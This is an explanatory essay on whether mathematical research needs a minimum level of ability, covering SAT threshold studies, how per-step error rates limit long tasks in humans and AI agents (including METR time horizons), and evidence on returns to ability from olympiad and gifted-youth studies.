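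Those percentages are so low mainly because they divide the exceptions by all the students in the subject, rather than by the students who scored below 600. The average score was 698 in both subjects, with a standard deviation of 72, so on a bell curve only about 55 mathematics students and 45 physics students would have been below 600. Of these, 2 in mathematics (about 4%) and 9 in physics (about 20%) reached 3.5. The physics rate is not negligible, especially since only about a third of all the physics students did so. The model without a threshold predicts about 6 exceptions in mathematics and 8 in physics. Physics therefore shows no sign of a threshold at 600 in the larger sample, and mathematics shows a weak sign that could easily be chance.

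The exceptions could have other causes. Zhou and colleagues mention lenient teachers, unusually hard work and a bad day at the SAT. Their averages also include elementary courses, where good grades are easier to get, whereas Hsu and Schombert counted only advanced courses. This difference could hide a real threshold for advanced work.

Dropout affects both studies and could bias them in either direction. Low scorers who did badly had mostly left, so those who remained may have been unusually determined, which would produce more exceptions to the threshold. But some of those who left or never tried might have succeeded, and the studies don't count them.

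Zhou and colleagues also used necessary condition analysis, which checks whether a graph of scores and grades is empty in the corner where people with low scores and high grades would be. The larger the empty area, the closer the result is to 1. They got 0.09 for both subjects, which counts as small. Sorjonen and Melin (2023), in *Necessary condition analysis has either low specificity or low sensitivity*, concluded from simulations that the method tends either to find necessary conditions where there are none or to miss real ones. Tynan, Crede and Harms (2020), in *Are individual characteristics and behaviors necessary-but-not-sufficient conditions for academic success?*, had earlier found the pattern for admission scores, but also for class attendance, perseverance and a belief that one's abilities can grow. Because the pattern appears for so many characteristics and behaviors, finding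 it here is weak evidence that mathematics has a special minimum.

Single courses are the better place to look for a jump, because students have not yet accumulated a record. Zhou and colleagues examined first grades in introductory organic chemistry for 47,238 students. Among students with mathematics scores below 400, 3% got an A. The share rose to 6%, 10%, 17% and 28% in successive bands of 100 points. The odds roughly doubled with each band, with no sharp jump at 600 or anywhere else. Westrick, Marini and Shaw (2025), in *An In-Depth Exploration of SAT Math Scores*, found a similarly steady rise among 152,829 students taking their first university mathematics course. Average grades in successive score bands were 1.73, 2.20, 2.71, 3.08 and 3.38. Westrick and colleagues work for the College Board, which publishes the SAT and has an interest in showing that it predicts grades, but a sharp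 threshold would have served that interest just as well.

These results fit the first half of Hsu and Schombert's explanation, that success in one course rises smoothly with the score. They are weaker evidence about advanced pure mathematics, where a course might consist almost entirely of proofs. None of these studies separately measured individual grades in such courses, so success in them could still jump at some score.

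### Preparation or ability

A low score could mean that a student lacks the ability for university mathematics or that nobody has taught them enough school mathematics. Hsu and Schombert do not settle which. If the score measures preparation, they suggest that students below 600 should spend perhaps a year on the basics before starting the degree. If it measures general mental ability, even very determined students below 600 are unlikely to master the subject, and raising them above that score would take much more than a preparatory course.

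Scores are fairly stable, which seems to favour ability. In Hsu and Schombert's companion paper, students who retook the SAT typically gained only 20 to 30 points per section, and their scores correlated at about 0.75 with those on a graduate entrance test taken four or more years later. But students don't ordinarily get a year of intensive teaching before a retake, and someone who fell behind at school may stay behind for years, so we would expect stable scores under either explanation.

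Aere (2025) reports for the San Diego broadcaster KPBS that the share of new students at the University of California, San Diego, who needed remedial mathematics rose from 1 in 200 in 2020 to about 1 in 8 in 2025. People's underlying ability cannot have changed that much in five years. The pandemic had disrupted the students' schooling, but changes in admissions also brought in different students, and a working group at UC San Diego attributes the problem to a combination of factors. The figures therefore show that readiness for university mathematics can shift without any change in ability, but they don't show how much lost readiness good teaching could restore.

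The kind of preparation matters as well. Rach and Heinze (2017), in *The transition from school to university in mathematics*, followed 182 first-semester mathematics students. They found that prior knowledge of mathematics as scientists practise it and the ability to develop suitable ways of learning mattered most, while general school resources such as interest and confidence made only a marginal difference. Both of the main factors are at least partly teachable. To separate preparation from ability, researchers would have to give randomly chosen low scorers a year or more of good teaching and see how many later reached 3.5. Hsu and Schombert called for such data in 2010, and none of the later threshold studies provides it.

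### From good grades to new theorems

Even a firm threshold for grades would not establish a threshold for research. Undergraduates solve problems with known answers, usually using methods they learned that term, and each problem must fit into an exam or a week's homework. A researcher may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has an answer. Research could therefore demand more ability than coursework, but it also lets people work slowly, choose a narrow topic and ask colleagues for help. It also requires less consistency than earning good grades, because one good theorem can make up for many failed attempts.

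Grades also affect who is admitted to doctoral programmes. If programmes reject nearly everyone with an average below 3.5, few people with low SAT scores will become mathematicians, whether or not they could have proved anything new. A survey of working mathematicians would then find hardly anyone who had scored below 600, partly because of the admission rule.

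## How small error rates decide long tasks

A single false step in a proof can leave the conclusion unsupported. When every step of a long task has to succeed, a small difference in accuracy at each step can separate a mind that nearly always finishes from one that almost never does.

If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all of them succeed is p^n.

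| Chance of success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically nil | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from setting p^H equal to 0.5 and solving for the length H, which gives H = ln 0.5 / ln p. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to minus the error rate, so H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

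*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress in AI can look slower than it is. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a score on short questions, but it makes the feasible chain ten times as long. The same arithmetic also has a pessimistic reading, in which errors accumulate until any long task fails.

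The resulting threshold is sharper on its lower side. A mind that completes a long chain of steps half the time would succeed about 0.1% of the time if it made ten times as many errors per step, and about 93% of the time if it made a tenth as many. A tenfold fall or rise in its odds of success would instead give 9% and 91%. The 0.1% and 93% figures are nearly the same for any long chain, so adding steps raises the accuracy a mind needs without making the threshold much sharper.

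### Sudden jumps in language models

This arithmetic was central to a well-known dispute about AI. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities" in language models. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition of these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some tests, models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and much better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of such abilities.

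Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens (words or parts of words) are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Someone who tested only a few model sizes could easily see a sudden jump in these scores. On measures that give partial credit, Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth improvement, and they suggested that emergent abilities might be a mirage.

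"Mirage" is a fair word for the apparent abruptness of changes inside the models, but it is misleading about what the models can do. A ten-digit sum with eight correct digits is still wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure capability. A soft threshold in capability can be real even though accuracy on each step rises smoothly.

Some later evidence also points to jumps that smoother scoring does not remove. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear once a model's loss in pre-training, the first stage of training, falls below a tipping point, even when measured continuously. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence of a real reorganisation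 in small models, though these measures are far removed from mathematical ability.

Some explanations involve neither scoring nor a reorganisation. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the view that larger models get predictably better at using the examples people include in a prompt, while further training improves their ability to follow instructions. So a model might pass a test partly because it can now work out what the test requires.

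The tipping point in loss can't be the full explanation either. In late 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training losses of its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though the models were almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress between them mainly to later stages of training. The same post quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, so loss can fall smoothly without anyone being able to tell which chains are about to become feasible.

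### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Long tasks usually require knowledge and planning as well as accuracy. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure accuracy alone, so they supplied the knowledge and the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

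They first tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, but accuracy fell as the turns went by. The larger models went longer without a mistake, although nearly all the models could do a single step.

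To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they planted, the less often the model correctly added the new number to the previous total at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did this almost perfectly after a long series of correct answers, but still got worse when some of those answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow errors with more errors.

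Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Telling other models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even large models failed beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, Gemini would make one error in about 540 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,750. Both would then be more than 99.8% accurate on single steps, even though GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

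These were the leading models of 2025, and the task is artificial. It has one correct plan, and the numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues say that doing better at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The experiment shows that models can fail solely because a task is long, even when there is nothing left to work out.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of how success falls with length on METR's first 170 tasks, which were mostly about software. In his explanation, an AI agent (a model that works through a task with tools) has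 a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate.

A constant hazard rate is the chain model with minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough for such noisy data. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three or so.

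Humans fitted the pattern less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes, or the graph may have combined people of very different ability.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

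exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s scales the curve to longer or shorter tasks, and k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and declines when k is smaller. Hamilton's values of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

The choice of curve matters most when the work must be highly reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. Another curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long, but the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

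### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

The hazard may only appear to decline. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that an agent gets through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent then succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant and the same for all tasks, those rates would be 50%, 25% and 6%. The hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to decline with length because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

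Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, for the curves people have fitted, success rates at different task lengths cannot rule it out, or even rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rises within tasks. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single attempt at a two-hour task. The two rates match for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length and the hazard within each task is constant. If the hazard rises within tasks, the success rate for single attempts will fall to the rate for paired attempts before the task length doubles.

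Zhao looked for this in METR's data, focusing on models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The typical match came at about 1.3 times the length in METR's first set of tasks and 1.4 times in the second. When Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times, he found statistically significant evidence of a rising hazard for all five such models in the first set, but for only three of five in the second. The evidence in the second set disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human attempts. No model showed significant evidence of a declining hazard.

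The results are a good reason to doubt that the hazard declines, but only weak evidence that it rises. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because early errors might cause later ones, as in the adding experiment, or a task that takes a human twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an AI. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths.

The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how many steps it has. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

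### METR's latest figures

By May 2026, AI had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

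The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A horizon of a week also does not mean that AI can replace an employee for a week. METR's human times come from people with little or no background on the task, who take longer than someone already familiar with the project. Most tasks in its earlier suites were self-contained, with success criteria a computer could check.

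Everyday research looks harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites such data as evidence that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The two sets of figures measure different work, and OpenAI was assessing its own agents, but the gap between a few hours and a week is still large enough to matter.

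If the hazard were constant, the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on the shorter tasks would fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long, well below the 35% that OpenAI reports. But the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing certain kinds of code. Because the tasks differ so much in difficulty, the slow decline is weak evidence about what happens within a task.

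### Catching mistakes

The formula p^n applies only if errors are never corrected, but people reread their work, test claims on small examples and notice when an answer makes no sense. Suppose someone errs on 1% of steps but catches nine errors in ten and redoes those steps. About 0.1% of steps then contain an uncaught error, and the task length they can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to almost 700, the same gain as if they had made a tenth as many errors in the first place.

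Someone who errs on 10% of steps but catches 99% of the errors does nearly as well, at about 620 steps. A weaker mind can therefore make up for many slips if it recognises mistakes much better than it avoids them. Transcripts of failed attempts in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggest that newer models adapt better to mistakes, whereas older ones repeated unsuccessful actions.

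Mathematics is unusually well suited to checking work in stages, because a mathematician can divide a proof into lemmas, intermediate results that can be proved and checked separately. Someone who gets 99% of steps right has about a 1 in 1,140 chance of writing a 700-step proof without an error. If the proof is divided into 70 lemmas of ten steps each, they will get each lemma right about 90% of the time. By reliably checking each lemma and redoing any that fail, they can finish the proof in about 77 attempts at a lemma on average, a tenth more work than writing it once. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, can provide such a check.

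METR notes that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task. Many workers could divide those problems among themselves, and they could do the same with part of a long proof once someone has found the right lemmas. Finding the lemmas is harder to divide, and a checker that confirms a lemma is correct does not confirm that it helps prove the theorem.

### Long chains or missing ideas

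Suppose a proof also needs an idea that a given mind has with probability q. The chance of success is then q·p^n. If q is one in a million, the chance of success is at most one in a million, even with perfect accuracy everywhere else. The chain model explains why people who could manage every step might still fail at a long proof, but not why someone never thinks of a particular step.

Repeated attempts at the same problem should help distinguish random slips from a missing idea. A mind that slips at random will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, with its errors in different places, while one that lacks the necessary idea will keep getting stuck at the same point.

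METR found a hint of the second pattern in software tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every run, it would have succeeded on all six for fewer than 2% of the tasks. The tasks are similar in length, so length alone can't explain these differences. Six failures don't prove that a task is impossible, though, since an agent with a 10% chance per run would fail all six about half the time.

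In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The number of steps presumably doesn't explain this failure, since the models can finish a week of programming. They may lack judgment about what is worth measuring, or their training may have been less suitable, since developers find it easier to train models on work that a computer can score.

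Many human mathematicians can follow a proof they could never have found, which is the best reason to think that ideas are the obstacle for them. Once they have the plan, they are accurate enough to get through all the steps. But an insight may be the end of a long chain of ordinary steps, most of them wrong turns that never appear in the published proof. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving weaker mathematicians only the key idea and asking them to complete the proof. If most of them succeeded, the idea had been the obstacle, but if they still failed, and in different places, the rest of the chain was too long for them.

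## Whether more ability keeps paying above the threshold

Someone able enough to prove new theorems might gain a great deal from more ability, or hardly anything. According to the "good enough" hypothesis, a person needs a certain amount of ability, and beyond that, drive, training and luck decide who achieves most. According to the "more is better" hypothesis, extra ability keeps adding to achievement, even among people who already have far more than most. If achievement rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, the first hypothesis puts the upper bend, where the gains start to shrink, well inside the human range, and the second puts it near the top of that range or beyond.

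Psychologists call the good-enough view the threshold hypothesis. Their threshold is the level above which extra ability stops helping, whereas the threshold in mathematics is the minimum ability that research requires. *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, an essay that rejects the view, describes the usual version, in which a higher IQ brings little further benefit above about 120. Roughly one person in eleven scores above 120.

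### Differences within the top 1%

An ordinary test can't show whether more ability still helps above a threshold, because very able people get nearly every question right. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue in *Intellectual Precocity* that a fair comparison needs a harder test, a large sample, several kinds of success that few people achieve, and enough years for people to become experts. They lead the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave children the SAT by the age of 13, years before they would normally take it. At that age, a mathematics score of 500 put a child in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

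Lubinski and Benbow divided over 2,300 participants from the top 1% into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or literary work, got a patent, or reached the top 5% of incomes. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2% of people earn a doctorate and about 1% get a patent.

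Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups from the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of 320 people in their own study, 44% earned doctorates, 15% obtained patents and 11% held tenured (permanent) posts at a university or college. In a separate group of 259 from Duke University's talent search, the figures were 37%, 9% and 7.5%. Both hypotheses predict that gifted children will do well, so comparing these high rates with the general population's doesn't help to choose between the two. The comparison between quarters of the top 1% does count against a plateau.

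To check whether the higher scorers had simply gone further in education, Park, Lubinski and Benbow grouped 1,586 participants by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate (*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, 2008). Within each group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern holds after controlling for the quality of the university. *Horsepower matters; psychometrics works* (2009), a post on Hsu's blog, says these results "strongly refute" the claim that IQ above 120 doesn't matter, at least in science and engineering.

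These results refute a plateau at 120, because everyone in the sample was above that level. They don't show the shape of the curve higher up, since the top quarter could outdo the bottom quarter whether the curve was rising steeply or already flattening. They also can't fully separate the effects of ability and teaching. A child who scores 700 at 13 has probably had good teaching already and may get more of it because of the score. Lubinski and Benbow report that enough educational support makes outstanding careers more likely.

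Several other papers reach similar conclusions. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed 1,975 people in the top 1% until age 33. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) also rejected the plateau, while stressing that interests and preferences about how to live affect people's careers too. Lubinski and Benbow co-authored all these papers, which draw largely on the same long-running project, so they are not independent confirmations.

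One of the project's comparisons is consistent with both hypotheses. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before the age of 13 with 586 graduate students at top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally successful. It is impressive that a single childhood test picked out people who would do as well as those whom professors had chosen after years of study. But few of the graduate students can have been in the top 1 in 10,000. If they were less able on average, their interest in the subject and perseverance seem to have made up the difference.

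It also matters which ability a person has more of. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who took a test of spatial ability as well as the SAT. By age 48, 160 of them had published or obtained a patent. Their SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in whether their work was in the humanities and social sciences, medicine and biology, the mathematical and physical sciences, or patents. Adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. People who published in the mathematical and physical sciences tended to be strong in mathematical, verbal and spatial ability, so a further gain in one may help less if the others are weak.

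### Whole populations and top earners

Studies of whole populations also give little support to a plateau. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) compared test scores from youth with later education, work, health and social life, using four long-running studies with 48,558 participants in the United States and Britain. Straight lines described most of the relationships well, and curves usually explained only about 0.1% more of the variation in outcomes. They found no level beyond which a higher score stopped helping.

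Such samples are too broad to tell us much about mathematicians. Only about 490 of the 48,558 participants would be in the top 1% of ability, and perhaps five in the top 1 in 10,000. The curve could bend sharply at that level of ability without affecting the overall fit.

The strongest evidence for the good-enough view comes from Sweden. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 men with their scores on a military entrance test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

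Keuschnigg and colleagues, however, show how able high earners are, while the good-enough hypothesis is about how much highly able people achieve. Average ability can level off or fall among the top earners even if greater ability still improves a person's chance of becoming one. Suppose that 10% of people are very able, and that 60% of them get well-paid jobs, compared with 15% of everyone else. The very able will then make up about 31% of people in well-paid jobs. Now suppose that the largest fortunes depend mostly on luck, so that 2 in 1,000 very able people make one, compared with 1 in 1,000 others. The very able will then make up only about 18% of people with such fortunes. The richest group is less able on average than the group below it, even though very able people are twice as likely as others to make a fortune.

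The Swedish result is therefore good evidence that top pay is a poor sign of exceptional ability, but weak evidence that exceptional ability adds nothing to pay. It is even weaker evidence that exceptional ability adds nothing in mathematics, because connections and rising markets can raise someone's pay but can't make a false proof correct.

### What olympiad scores predict

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, lets researchers compare people who were all exceptional at mathematics as teenagers. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22% had earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each additional point in the contest was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance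 of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations.

When each point raises citations by a constant percentage, each point adds more citations than the one before. At 4.5% per point, ten points multiply citations by 1.045^10, or about 1.55. If a contestant with a low score could expect 100 citations, contestants ten, twenty and thirty points higher could expect 155, 241 and 374. The three ten-point steps add 55, 86 and 133 citations.

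These percentages are hard to interpret because most contestants never published any mathematics, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Agarwal and Gaulé therefore added one to every count before taking logarithms. As a result, the 2.6% mostly reflects higher scorers being more likely to become mathematicians. Among contestants with a doctorate, each additional point was still associated with about 2.4% more publications and 4% more citations.

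We can combine the two effects into a rough estimate of average output, starting from the average score of 16 and counting only publications by people with doctorates.

| Points scored | Share with a mathematics doctorate | Publications per doctorate holder, relative to 6 points | Publications per contestant, relative to 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 22% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 26 | 32% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
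| 36 | 42% | 2.0 | 7.3 |

The last column rises by 1.4, then 2.0, then 2.9. High scorers are more likely to do research and more productive when they do it, and the two advantages multiply.

Olympiad points do not measure ability in equal steps, though. Each contest has two problems that are usually harder than the rest, and points on these predicted later success better than points on the others. Rescaling the points could straighten the output curve, but it would also bend the line for the share of contestants with doctorates, which rises roughly linearly with points.

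Olympiad scores alone explained about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations. Many strong contestants chose other work. Only 32% of medallists took a doctorate in mathematics, and Agarwal and Gaulé searched for the medallists online and found 24% in academic mathematics. Contestants with higher scores achieve considerably more in mathematics on average, but any one contestant's future is still very uncertain.

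A medal might also help its winner directly, by creating opportunities or building confidence. Slightly fewer than half of contestants win one, and the cut-offs change every year. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned gold, 21 silver and 11 bronze. Agarwal and Gaulé compared people just above a cut-off with people just below it, who had nearly the same score but a lesser medal or none. Those just below did about as well later on. Among gold medallists, those with more points did better later.

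This counts against the medal as the main cause, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with a better medal doing anything from reducing publications by about 12% to raising them by about 17%, which is roughly the gain that six extra points would predict. The comparison also can't rule out other benefits of early success, because a teenager who narrowly misses gold has still been to the national training camp and met other keen young mathematicians.

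### Fifty times likelier to win a Fields Medal

The gap was widest for the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaulé estimate that an olympiad gold medallist who has earned a mathematics doctorate is fifty times more likely to win one than someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics programme.

The ratio depends on very few people, since the reported rates imply about five Fields Medals among the 145 such gold medallists and six among the 9,049 graduates of top-ten programmes. Five winners out of 145 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 8%, which would put the ratio between about 15 and 120. *Talent matters* (2018), an earlier draft by Agarwal and Gaulé, gave the ratio as two orders of magnitude. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the gold medallists' advantage is almost certainly large.

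Mathematicians can win a Fields Medal without having won an olympiad medal. Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded from 1994 to 2018, 14 went to former olympiad medallists and 12 to people who had never won an olympiad medal, some of whom may never have entered. Olympiad contestants also have only hours to solve problems already known to have solutions, so they get no credit for choosing a good question or working on one for years.

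### Why output varies more than ability

The best olympiad score was 42, less than three times the average of 16. The most cited contestant had 11,062 citations, roughly 320 times the average of about 35 and almost 7% of the total for all 4,710 contestants. Statisticians call a distribution like that of the citations heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total.

The physicist William Shockley offered an explanation in his 1957 paper *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*. To publish a paper, he argued, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist in making changes. Shockley treated output as the product of these eight factors, so someone 50% better at each would produce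 about 25 times as much (1.5^8). If the factors were added instead, the same person would produce only 50% more. In DragonGod's thread, Gwern suggested a shorter version of the same model, in which mathematical output is a product of intelligence, ideas and hard work.

Few people are 50% better at everything, so differences in output depend heavily on whether people who are strong on one of the eight factors tend to be strong on the others. Suppose the best person in a thousand on each factor is 1.9 times as good as the median person. If the factors are unrelated, hardly anyone will be outstanding at all eight, and the most productive person in a thousand will produce about six times as much as the median. If the same people lead on every factor, the most productive person will produce about 170 times as much. The factors are probably somewhat correlated, which would put the real ratio between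 six and 170.

When output is the product of eight factors, the returns to intelligence rise only if intelligence improves more than one of them. A mind that is 50% better at one factor would produce 50% more. A mind that is 50% better at three would produce 3.4 times as much, and at all eight, 25 times as much. Intelligence plausibly helps with finding problems, solving them and recognising what matters, but it helps much less with the determination to resubmit a rejected paper.

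The model can also imply something like a minimum, because a person who is close to zero on any factor will produce almost nothing, however good they are at the rest. That factor could be opportunity rather than intelligence. Agarwal and Gaulé (2020), in the published version of *Invisible Geniuses*, report that contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. The 2018 version also suggests that talent and opportunity multiply, since each additional point was associated with about 3.1% more publications for contestants from high-income countries but only 1.7% more for those from low-income countries.

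Luck may be another factor in the product. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper was about equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. They modelled each paper's impact as Q, which stays the same throughout a scientist's career, times a random number that changes with every paper. Two scientists with the same Q can therefore have very different best papers, and so can one scientist in different years.

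Sinatra and colleagues inferred Q from citations, so it is not a measure of intelligence. It includes anything that regularly brings a scientist more citations, such as a famous name, good students or a popular subject. The model helps to separate lasting differences between scientists from chance, but it doesn't show how much of those differences is due to ability.

### The argument from Einstein

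*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a LessWrong post, argues that returns rise especially fast near the top. According to the post, Albert Einstein was only a little better than the other leading physicists at reasoning and at seeing deep connections, yet he accomplished far more. In 1905, he proposed that light comes in separate packets, or quanta, explained the jittering of tiny particles in water, published the special theory of relativity and derived E = mc². He later developed general relativity. The post concludes that a small gain in intelligence at Einstein's level makes an enormous difference, and that AI systems might improve very quickly once they reach it.

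The weak premise is that Einstein was only a little ahead of everyone else. Nobody measured how far ahead he was, and the post relies on the similarity of human brains and an assumed bell curve of intelligence. Among 10,000 people drawn from a bell curve, the best would on average lead the second best by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. But IQ scores follow a bell curve by design, and a commenter pointed out that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect intelligence itself to follow one at the extreme top. If Einstein was far ahead, his achievements can be explained without rising returns to intelligence.

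Einstein is also an example that people chose because of his results. If luck partly determined the careers of a thousand equally able physicists, one of them would still come out well ahead, and anyone who assumed that results reflect ability would conclude that this physicist had a special mind. Four major results in a single year make pure luck unlikely, but we can't tell from them how much luck contributed to his success.

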